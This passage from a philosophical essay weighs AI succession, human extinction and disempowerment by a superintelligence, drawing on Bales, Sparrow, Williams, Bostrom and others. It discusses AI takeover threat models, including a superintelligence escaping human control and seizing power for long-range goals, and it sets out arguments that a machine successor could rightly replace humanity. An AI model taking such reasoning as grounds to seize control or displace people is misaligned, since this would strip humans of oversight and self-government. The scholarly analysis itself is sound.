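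The last generation could suffer too, with nobody young enough to grow food or nurse the old. Benatar worries about this and suggests that creating some new people might be justified so that humanity could die out in phases. A superintelligence could make those births unnecessary by providing food and nursing, if it still cared about people's welfare once they had stopped having children.

### When killing everyone is not "human extinction"

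Some definitions of "humanity" include artificial descendants. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, humanity would survive even if the pi calculator killed every member of our species, because the calculator comes from Earth and is intelligent. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for our species and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. That definition might include a conscious superintelligence, but probably not an unconscious pi calculator.

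Such definitions have a sensible purpose. If people slowly evolved into a different species over the next million years, and every generation lived happily and loved its children, it would be odd to call the result a catastrophe. But under the same definitions, humanity would also survive a massacre by its successors, so we would still need another word for the massacre. Torres suggests that it would be more like genocide than the murder of all humanity, since the killer would count as part of "humanity".

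Two people can therefore agree that preventing human extinction is vital and still want different outcomes. One may want her grandchildren to have grandchildren, while the other would be content with a machine that had learned from both of them. Before relying on a promise to prevent human extinction, people would do well to ask whether keeping it requires Homo sapiens to survive.

### Do present lives depend on later ones?

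The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that extinction would damage the lives of people who never experienced it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers a world like that of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Nobody in that world dies early, but Scheffler expects many people would become despondent and lose interest in much of what they used to value.

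Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to people than their own survival. People carry on with their work even though they know they will die, but they might not if they knew that nobody would come after them. A cancer researcher, for example, may not expect a cure in her lifetime, but her work makes sense to her partly because other people will continue it and patients will eventually benefit.

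Scheffler's claim is partly a prediction about how people would feel, and it may be exaggerated. A good meal would taste the same, and relieving someone's toothache would be as worthwhile as ever. People know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and few stop doing research because of it. But if Scheffler is even partly right, the despondency would harm living people, which gives those who hold equivalence views more reason to object to a childless world than they seem to have. They could object to the second case in the table without supposing that the empty world is bad.

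An artificial successor could supply some of what Scheffler thinks people need. An astronomer might be content to know that machines would continue her survey of the stars. But a poet who writes in Welsh probably hopes for readers who grew up speaking it, and a cancer researcher needs there to be patients who can benefit from her work.

### Is a kind ruler a kind of doom?

People in AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI turning out disastrously. But "doom" can mean the pi calculator, a war that humanity loses to machines with rich lives of their own, a long decline in births, or a comfortable world in which machines are better company than people. These outcomes are not equally bad, and some people would not call the last one doom.

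Suppose two people both put p(doom) at 20%, counting permanent rule by a kind superintelligence as doom. The first gives a 19% chance to everyone dying and a 1% chance to kind rule, while the second gives 1% to everyone dying and 19% to kind rule. If a safety measure halved the chance that everyone would die but doubled the chance of kind rule, the first person's p(doom) would fall to 11.5% and the second's would rise to 38.5%. Whether the second person should oppose the measure depends on how bad kind rule would be compared with everyone dying.

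Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that disempowerment could mean:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example by finding food and shelter or making friends.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops.

A superintelligence that ruled kindly would not incapacitate people, and it might make it easier for them to build good lives, including the roughly 700 million who now live in extreme poverty. But if it made every important decision, it would disenfranchise people completely. Whether it would also dominate them depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they play. He does not disempower them,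 because they consent to his power and he uses it for their benefit. But unlike the players, who can leave the team, people could not leave a superintelligence that ruled the Earth.

He mostly leaves aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. A farmer who has never had a say in how his country is run might lose very little if a kind superintelligence replaced the dictator, and might gain a clinic. Even in a democracy, one voter among millions has almost no influence over civilisation. People would mostly lose powers they hold collectively, such as the ability to replace a government or abandon a bad policy.

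In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a grave danger that a superintelligence that escaped human control might put itself above every state. But if the system happened to be kind, everyone might gain a lot, because it could forbid nuclear war and enforce the ban.

Bales argues that AI systems have more reason to seize control of civilisation if their goals cover long periods and large areas. A system that wants everyone to be well for ever has such a goal, so its kindness might give it a reason to take control. He considers the case for expecting AI to gain such power speculative.

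### Freedom under a good master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if computers got control and we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if the machines were excellent owners. He relies on an idea of freedom from the republican tradition in political philosophy. On a more familiar view, people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want. The republican view also requires that nobody has the power to stop them at will.

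The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make, even if he never does. A rider may let a horse go wherever it likes, but the horse is not free while the rider holds the reins. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and may spend much of the day trying to keep the master in a good mood.

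Republicans accept power that citizens can check. A democratic government interferes in people's lives constantly, but citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow thinks people would have no such check on a superintelligence. It might consult them about everything and do as they asked, but only because it wanted to. He also thinks humans would fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans would know that they survived only as long as the superintelligence allowed.

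Engineers might try to build a system that could never want to act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that they could limit a superintelligence in this way, or that a system with such a limit would be a genuine agent. The system might also be stuck forever with a mistaken idea of human interests. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has strong reason to stop research that might produce it.

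It may seem strange that someone who never interferes can make others unfree. Germany could quickly occupy Luxembourg, but few people in Luxembourg feel like Germany's pets. A republican can reply that treaties, allies and German voters restrain the German government. A superintelligence might be restrained only by its own character, so people would need to be much more certain of its character than Luxembourgers need to be of Germany's.

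Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist. God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal, so he would be people's master even if he were good. Yet many people want God to exist, including some who do not believe in him. Luck thinks these people must reject one of the premises, and suggests rejecting the claim that people should want to be completely free.

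Luck supports this by comparing two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives humanity powerful technology, and people gradually become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every advanced alien civilisation before it can threaten their luxuries. In the first future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the superintelligence can act against human interests and stops humanity. Luck considers the second future better, even though the superintelligence dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while a suitable ruler can still step in when that is right.

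The comparison with God is less troubling for Sparrow than it looks. Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he does not want there to be a God. People who do want one usually mean a being that is good by nature, and no company can guarantee that about its product. In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't.

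The two futures show that total freedom for humanity would be a bad goal, but the victims in the first future are aliens. A state may stop its citizens from attacking their neighbours without running the rest of their lives. A superintelligence that could prevent massacres and do nothing else would be enough for the second future, if anyone could build one and be sure it would stay within those limits.

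Luck also points out that parents dominate their children, and that it would be bad for children if parents couldn't. But parents normally prepare their children to manage without them, and their authority ends when the children grow up. Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

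### Who would decide what to want?

A kind superintelligence that ruled over people could give them nearly everything they asked for, but they might still lose control. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses the term, control requires setting goals and achieving them, and the goals must not be settled in advance. Suppose a town votes for a new bridge and the superintelligence builds it. If it had already decided to build the bridge regardless of the vote, the townspeople got what they wanted but did not control the outcome.

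People can also have control over their own lives but not over humanity's future. Under a kind superintelligence, a woman might decide where to live, whom to marry and what to plant in her garden, but have no say in whether humanity settled other planets. Many people would be happy with that. It would seem worse to someone like Scheffler's cancer researcher, who would have patients to live for but no useful work if the superintelligence could find the cure in an afternoon.

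According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, control also requires the ability to change goals, and people can lose it if they can no longer replace a goal that has stopped serving them. This matters a great deal if a superintelligence rules permanently. In 1850, slavery was legal in Brazil and much of the United States, and hardly any women anywhere could vote in national elections. If a superintelligence had served the wishes of the people in charge that year ever since, it might have kept things that way.

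A wiser ruler would let people change their minds, but it would have to decide which changes were improvements and which were corruption of the kind that leads to war on the aliens in Luck's story. In 1850, many respectable people saw votes for women as corruption. Humanity has settled such questions slowly and often badly, through argument, elections and sometimes war. People could still argue under a permanent ruler, but the ruler would decide whether their arguments changed anything.

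## May humans take their own side?

At his 44th birthday celebration in July 2015, Elon Musk argued about AI with his friend Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines. He said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page finally called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. The two men stopped speaking soon afterwards.

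Metz and his colleagues interviewed two of the guests, but other accounts differ. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk was still telling the story in April 2026, around the time of his trial against OpenAI. Page's exact words matter less than the accusation that people who want humans to prevail are merely prejudiced.

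### Is preferring humans like racism?

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous. Singer's principle that equal interests deserve equal weight starts from human equality. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes him calling equality "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". People differ in intelligence and strength, but a clever person's toothache doesn't matter more than a dull person's. Racists go wrong by giving less weight to the interests of people of other races, and Singer argues that speciesists make the same mistake about members of other species.

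An interest, in this sense, is anything that can be good or bad for a being. Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* gives the example of a chicken, which has an interest in avoiding pain but presumably none in hearing the Beatles. If it has no interest in the music, excluding it from a concert does not wrong it.

This argument supports Page less than it seems to. It applies only to beings that have interests, and a machine that feels nothing may have none. It also gives human interests full weight, so a man who doesn't want machines to kill his children isn't asking for special treatment. And Singer's main point is that ability does not decide whose interests count, which is hard to reconcile with letting the best intelligence win.

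Astral Codex Ten says it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He could believe that English lives were worth as much as his own. The accusation of speciesism would be fairer against someone who let a million sentient machines suffer to spare one human a headache.

*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Shelly Kagan's conclusion that someone can believe human interests count for more without holding that belief out of prejudice. Kagan argues, roughly, that a person might think the matter over carefully and still find the belief obvious. Singer also has to rely on beliefs he finds obvious, such as that suffering matters. A critic can reply that a thoughtful racist might find it obvious that the interests of their own race count for more. Kagan's argument therefore shows that some people who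 favour humans have not been careless in their thinking, but it does not show that they are right.

### Williams and the helpful aliens

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argued that humans are more important to humans than other creatures are, but he did not claim that they matter more to the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view. In his view, people cannot fail a test of cosmic importance, since no such test exists. He mocked Bertrand Russell for dwelling on how tiny people are beside the stars, and quoted Frank Ramsey's remark that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

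One objection is that "she's human" is no better a reason for favoring someone than "she's white". Williams answered that racists rarely relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and served their own interests. People who hear that humans are trapped in a burning building send help without first claiming anything about human intelligence. Williams admitted that this difference doesn't prove that preferring humans is innocent, and that a critic could take it to show how deep the prejudice goes.

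Singer thinks that killing a person is especially serious because of features such as self-awareness and rationality, not because of her species. Williams asked why those features should matter morally if being human does not. If the answer is that people value them, people also value being human. If the answer is that the universe is simply better for containing rational beings, the argument again depends on cosmic importance.

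The only other creatures considered so far are animals, which cannot argue, so Williams imagined aliens who could. They are kind, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their peculiarities. Williams expected humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques.

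The collaborators would appeal to principles they shared with the aliens. But the aliens, who are fair-minded and know human history well, might decide that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. Williams thought that collaborators who then hesitated could not be sure their reluctance was more than another selfish prejudice. At that point, he wrote, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

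The story is a useful test because it has none of the features that make the pi calculator an easy case. But the collaborators have a better answer than Williams gives them. The principles they share with the aliens might include a rule against killing innocent people, and they could cite that rule without mentioning their species. The rule would help them less against the aliens' first proposal, which would kill nobody.

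Williams also doubted that anyone could be fully impartial. Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thought the experience would be unbearable, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer and Julian Savulescu object that he forgot about happiness, which might outweigh the suffering. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that an observer who really felt all that pain would find the pleasures little consolation. Perhaps so, but a judge can treat strangers fairly without sharing their pain. Williams shows that people can't care equally about everyone, but this doesn't settle what rules they should follow.

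### Could any group say the same?

The most serious objection to Williams is that any group could use his argument to favor its own members. Savulescu argues that racists could treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats being human. Singer points out that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, where the question makes doubt look like treason.

Grau answers that Williams was describing how racism has actually worked, not how it could work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but the problem remains. A landlord who turned away a black family out of loyalty to white people, without lying about the family, would still wrong them. So loyalty alone can't make it acceptable to favour humans.

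Group loyalty can justify a Basque parent's choice of a Basque school, but not a Basque surgeon's refusal to treat a bleeding Spaniard. Williams accepted that such loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and that opponents of speciesism are often right about how people treat animals. He also noticed that many critical people approve of group loyalty in weak groups and oppose it in dominant ones, though he didn't try to explain why. This is probably because loyalty in a weak group mostly protects its members, while in a strong group it often helps oppress others. Humans now have power over AI systems, but they would be the weaker party under a superintelligence. Loyalty to human beings might therefore justify resisting a sentient machine later, even if it doesn't justify mistreating one today.

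Savulescu also calls species an arbitrary category, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines that half of all people turn out to be made of silicon, and expects that hardly anyone would mind. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that the ordinary idea of a human being isn't the biological one, and that the silicon neighbours would still be "us". This is a good reply, but it makes the boundary less secure. If silicon people count as human because they have always lived among us, an AI that grew up in a family might one day count too.

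### Family, territory and valuable things

Nina Panickssery defends favouring humans without claiming that they are objectively better. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she compares to her love for her family. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to their own, but she expects them to want the same freedom to favour their families.

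One commenter replied that he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. People can have a drive without approving of it. But most people do approve of their love for their families after thinking about it, so Panickssery's preference can pass that test. A bigger difficulty is that humanity differs from a family. People love their sisters because of a shared life as well as shared genes, which is why they love adopted sisters too, but nearly all of the 8 billion humans are strangers to them.

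Panickssery's argument can survive this objection because it doesn't depend on anyone loving humanity. If each person may protect her own family and a superintelligence threatens every family, people can defend one another without any special feeling for humanity. The argument is weaker if the superintelligence threatens only some families. If it offered to spare one family in return for help against the rest, that family's answer would depend on whether its members cared about anyone else.

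People might also claim a right to keep their place in the world without proving that they make the best use of it. A widow with a large flat does not have to move out just because a family of six would enjoy it more, and she does not have to win a debate about total happiness to stay. Such a right is attractive because it protects people who are bad at arguing, as everyone might be in a debate with a superintelligence.

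AI systems could make the same argument. If anyone may pursue a goal simply because it is their own, the pi calculator may pursue more digits of pi. A defender can answer that the right lets its holders keep what they have but not take what others have, so an AI could not seize the farms. But that answer favours whoever acquired things first. John Locke thought that people could claim unowned land only if they left "enough, and as good" for others, and a sentient machine created when humans already owned every power station could complain that they had left it nothing. The right also would not stop people from losing their place by selling the farms fairly, one at a time.

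The left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different reason in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that people should be biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. Someone who cares about a painting wants that painting to survive, not just for the wall to hold as much beauty as possible. Cohen also described an eraser that he had used for decades and would not have exchanged for a new one, though nobody else had to share this personal attachment.

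If Cohen is right, a better successor is not enough to justify ending humanity. People, their languages and their friendships have value now, and a superior replacement would not preserve them. His argument covers only what is valuable, so it doesn't protect injustice. He also called this preference for existing valuable things a bias, so a large enough gain could outweigh it, though he didn't say how large. His argument allows people to add new kinds of minds as long as they don't destroy the old ones to make room. Once valuable artificial minds exist, it protects them too.

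Religious defenders of humanity usually want a firmer reason than bias for taking humanity's side. In 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* summarises it as holding that AI is neither inherently evil nor morally neutral, that it can't replace what is valuable about humans, and that treating it as God is idolatry. In Catholic teaching, every person has dignity because God made humans in his image. That dignity doesn't depend on ability, so a newborn has as much of it as a physicist, and the existence of a superintelligence wouldn't reduce it.

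God-given dignity would protect people very well if it were real, but it relies on the kind of cosmic importance that Williams rejected, and people who do not believe in God need another basis for dignity. Kant based it on the capacity to act on moral reasons. A superintelligence could then have dignity too, but babies are as hard to include as they were under Buchanan's threshold. Neither version implies that humans should be in charge, but both forbid treating a person as mere material, a rule that a wise superintelligence could respect.

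The Hastings Center also describes a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, who thinks AI is becoming something like God. The Center responds with Plato's question of whether things are good because God chooses them. It argues that, whatever one thinks about God, nothing would become good merely because an AI chose it.

### How much partiality would people need?

Partiality comes in degrees, and a little can be enough. Suppose that people and digital minds again share 100 units of electricity, with the same welfare figures as before, but that someone now counts human welfare *w* times as heavily as digital welfare. If people get *x* units, the weighted total is

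100*w*√*x* + 50(100 − *x*).

It is highest when √*x* = *w*, so the best share for people is *w*² units, up to 100. The results below assume that people also need at least 5 units to stay alive.

| Weight on human welfare | Best share for people | Left for digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 95 |
| 3 | 9 | 91 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

Giving human welfare only about 1.12 times the weight of the digital minds' welfare is enough to keep people alive, and most parents favor their own children over strangers by far more than that. But if the digital minds gained 500 from each unit instead of 50, the weight would have to be above 11, so a given degree of partiality stops protecting people when the other side benefits enough. Partiality can also go too far. With the gain at 50, a weight of 10 leaves the digital minds with nothing, which might kill them.

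### What an impartial view already protects

People who reject all partiality do not have to accept these calculations. Being impartial means counting everyone's claims equally, which doesn't require caring only about the total. Each living human has a claim not to be killed, and creating a better replacement doesn't remove that claim. If a hospital killed a gloomy patient and used the savings to help a couple have a cheerful baby, the world might contain more happiness, but the patient would have lost everything, and the baby would not have missed anything by never existing.

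Even Singer, a utilitarian, has argued that beings with plans for their own future are not replaceable in this way. His argument protects most humans, but it protects newborn babies much less strongly. Williams's view and Catholic teaching both protect babies too, and many readers will count that in their favour.

So a person can oppose a superintelligence's massacre of humans without being partial to humans. She would object just as firmly if humans were about to massacre peaceful, sentient machines. Partiality makes more difference when nobody dies, as in the aliens' first proposal, or when there isn't enough for both sides. If a lifeboat has one place left and a human and an equally deserving machine are both in the water, an impartial rescuer might toss a coin, while a rescuer who shares Williams's view would probably save the human.

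### Threats that are not to blame

Williams thought it would be crazy to debate the aliens' rights if they proposed to eat us. He quoted the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said of an attacking tiger, "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Moral philosophers have nevertheless debated when people may kill an attacker who has done nothing wrong.

The standard example comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Someone throws an innocent man down a well, and you are at the bottom. His fall will kill you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Helen Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), argues that people may kill an innocent person who would otherwise kill them. Jeff McMahan is more doubtful, because he thinks people usually lose their protection against defensive force by being responsible for a wrongful threat, and the falling man is not responsible for the threat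 he poses.

McMahan's standard of responsibility is easy to meet, however. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car swerves towards a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but he chose to drive and knew that cars can kill, so McMahan thinks the pedestrian may harm him to defend herself. An AI system that understood the risks of its plans and went ahead might be like the driver. One that couldn't understand moral reasons would be more like the falling man, and its makers would be more like the driver.

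If the pi calculator feels nothing, stopping it is no worse than diverting a rockfall. If it can feel but is not responsible for what it does, Frowe's view still allows people to defend themselves. Even if McMahan's doubts are right, stopping it would probably be permissible, because many philosophers who would forbid killing one innocent person to save another would allow killing one to save 8 billion. That argument is weaker if the threat consists of a billion blameless, sentient copies.

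Defensive force must also be necessary and proportionate. A woman who can escape an attacker by closing a door may not shoot him. These conditions may be easier to meet with software, since engineers could stop a dangerous system and keep a copy to restart safely later, which no one can do with a human attacker. Whether stopping a sentient system would harm it depends on whether being stopped is more like sleep or death. People who decide not to build a system do not harm it, because it does not yet exist.

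### Where partiality runs out

None of these arguments excuses cruelty to AI systems that have moral status. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but he may not steal from another child to pay for it or torment that child for fun. People might similarly be entitled to keep enough power stations for themselves, but not to make sentient machines suffer for small conveniences. Grau insists that being human is one moral consideration among others, and he allows that a non-human could sometimes have a status equal to a human's or higher. This limit is harder to apply when people are unsure which machines can feel, but they should still avoid needlessly harming a machine that might.

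Partiality also gives little guidance about people not yet born. A woman can object to a superintelligence that would kill her or her children, but she has never met the humans of the year 12000, and they may resemble her no more than some machines would. Panickssery accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the last and approves of the next. She thinks she might also accept a fast computer simulation of the process, provided everyone in it lived a full life. But a long series of approved changes could produce almost any kind of descendant, including ones who are not biological.

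Cohen's bias can extend to humanity's future, since someone who values humanity as it exists can want it to continue. This bias and Scheffler's claim that the value of present lives depends on later ones both give people now living a reason to hope for human descendants. But neither shows that a later generation would wrong anyone if it chose, without pressure or deception, to raise artificial children instead.

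## What should people feel and do?

Philosophers of emotion often ask whether an emotion fits its object. Fear fits a snake that might be venomous, but not a garden hose. This is different from asking whether the emotion is useful or polite. A joke at a funeral can be funny even though nobody should laugh. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warn against concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. Similarly, fear of superintelligence may make people miserable, but that doesn't show they have nothing to fear.

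Fear makes sense when a bad outcome is possible but not certain. A woman waiting for biopsy results has reason to be afraid, but also to hope, because the news could still be good. If her husband dies, she has reason to grieve, because the loss is certain. Acceptance makes sense for things she can't change. If the biopsy shows cancer, she might accept the diagnosis while still arguing about which treatment to try.

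If human loss would be bad, both fear and hope are appropriate now, since nobody knows whether it will happen. Grief for humanity would be premature, although a translator might already grieve for a profession that AI has taken over. Acceptance is appropriate for what nobody can change, such as the fact that researchers know how to train AI systems, but not for what governments can still decide, such as who may build the data centres.

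This doesn't settle the question for someone who endorses succession, because fear of a good outcome is misplaced even when that outcome is uncertain. So when people disagree about what to feel, they often disagree about how valuable the successor would be.

### Grim forecasts and continued effort

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that they are merely pessimists. Some readers argue that, because there are both hopeful and frightening stories about AI, a sensible person should settle on a middling probability of disaster. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond with the example of a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Someone could write hundreds of stories in which this comes true, but it would still be very unlikely, because something so specific would hardly happen unless someone powerful was trying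 to bring it about. They think a future that is good for humans is similarly specific.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that counting stories is a poor way to forecast. But AI companies are trying to bring about a future with humans in it, and they train their systems on human writing, whereas nobody is breeding purple whales. The comparison with purple whales works only if those efforts have little effect on a superintelligence's goals, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even someone who thinks the odds are fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support aggressive international action.

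Yudkowsky was gloomier in a post he published on 1 April 2022, usually known as "Death with Dignity". It announced a new strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The announcement was partly an April Fool's joke, but he was serious in predicting that humanity would almost certainly fail to align a superintelligence. He thought people should try to improve humanity's chances anyway, so that it would at least die with more dignity. He also warned readers against abandoning ordinary ethics for desperate schemes.

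Eliezer Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. But the second improvement would save about 167 times as many lives in expectation, so dignity is a bad measure for choosing between them. It is better as encouragement for someone who can only make the first kind of improvement.

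The "Death with Dignity" strategy seems to have been meant largely to encourage people. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing. They lie in bed depressed or spend their salaries on short-term pleasures. If they aim for dignity instead, they can succeed at something every day.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls the idea of dying with dignity demotivating and depressing, even for someone who accepts the forecast. In card games, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A good player with only one out plays as though it will come, since nothing else can help. But it is dangerous to count on too many outs. A plan that needs three independent lucky events, each with a 10% chance, will work once in a thousand times, and a player who has stopped thinking about the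 odds may not notice.

The philosopher Mara van der Lugt offers a less mathematical reason to continue. Her main example is climate change. Rochelle (2025), in *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique*, describes the attitude she recommends as a way between resignation, blind panic and false hope. According to the publisher's summary of her book *Hopeful Pessimism*, people should avoid fatalism and self-serving resignation rather than pessimism. She worries that optimists give up too quickly when things go badly, as New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* explains. Pessimists can last longer because they never relied on success.

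The hope she has in mind depends on values more than on expectations. Her example is the 1943 Warsaw ghetto uprising, whose Jewish fighters had almost no chance of winning. She thinks they were still right to fight, for the sake of justice, dignity and solidarity. Someone who thinks a superintelligence will probably destroy humanity could refuse to help build it for the same reasons, even if refusing made no difference.

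Van der Lugt's view fits climate change better than superintelligence for two reasons. She points out that people will still have suffering to prevent after the climate passes a point of no return. The same might be true of a disempowered humanity, but extinction would leave nobody to help. She also thinks that on the climate "we know what we have to do". People who fear superintelligence do not agree on what to do, and a badly designed ban could make things worse. People who consider an effort worthwhile whatever comes of it may also become careless about whether it works.

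She considers a case that resembles disempowerment more closely. The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote about the Crow, a Native American people whose way of life collapsed when settlers took over the plains. A Crow warrior could win honour by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat past it. Once the wars had ended and the tribe lived on a reservation, he could still plant the stick, but it no longer meant anything. Lear admired the chief Plenty Coups for hoping that some good life would be possible even though he couldn't yet imagine it. People under a kind superintelligence might need the same sort of hope if it did all the work they had taken pride in.

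### Build quickly, wait or never build?

Suppose a superintelligence replaced humanity as the main power on Earth. The world it made might or might not be worth more than one that people controlled.

| Policy | If the successor's world is worth more | If it is not worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | The better world comes soon, unless haste produces a worse successor | People lose the better world for good |
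| Delay | The better world comes later | People keep their world and can still decide against building |
| Never build | The better world never comes | People keep their world, but may miss other benefits of AI |

Delay is never the best or the worst result in the table. If the successor's world would last a billion years, we would lose one ten-millionth of it by waiting a century. If the successor's world would be worse, waiting might save everything. Someone who doesn't know which hypothesis is true therefore risks far less by waiting than by hurrying.

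The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general version of this argument in 1974. If a developer wants to flood a valley, the community can preserve it this year and flood it next year, but it can't flood the valley first and preserve it later. Preserving the valley is therefore worth something extra as long as people may learn more about its value. Even a decision never to build a superintelligence is less final than a decision to build one, because a later generation could reverse it, unless a war or an asteroid had wiped out humanity first.

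But waiting to learn more is useful only if what people learn could change their decision. Suppose the human world is worth 1, the successor's world is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, and people can find out which if they wait. Building at once is then worth 5 on average. Waiting is worth 5.5, minus any loss from the delay, because people would build only if the news was good. Now suppose their research gives the right answer only 80% of the time. If it found that the successor's world was worthless, there would still be a 20% chance that it was worth 10. Building would then be worth 2 on average, which is more than the human world's 1, so people who cared only about the average would build whatever the research found, and waiting would gain them nothing. In this example, the research has to be right more than 90% of the time to be of any use.

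Delay has another advantage, however, which doesn't depend on answering the moral question. Researchers could use the time to make the successor better or safer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated how much this could matter to a utilitarian. He began with an argument for hurrying. If people could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, then each second of delay costs the potential for at least a hundred trillion human lives. But those galaxies will last for billions of years. If a billion years of civilisation are at stake, one percentage point of that future is

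0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

A utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years if it reduces existential risk by one percentage point. The same calculation applies if the civilisation isn't human, so someone who hopes for a worthy successor has as much reason to be patient as someone who hopes for human descendants. The calculation depends on the delay reducing the risk, and on counting people who may never exist as much as people who already do.

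### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters much more to someone who counts only existing people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what would be best for existing people. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make.

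In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. An aligned superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If there is a chance *x* that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. That limit is high largely because of the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

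The choice is different if people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom gives a formula for how long to wait to maximise life expectancy, and the table shows the results for a few cases.

| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
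| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Waiting to launch often isn't worthwhile when safety improves very slowly, because people die in the meantime. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it has dropped to about 19%. That is slightly worse than the one-in-six risk in a round of Russian roulette. Bostrom would reply that people who refuse the risk are going to die anyway.

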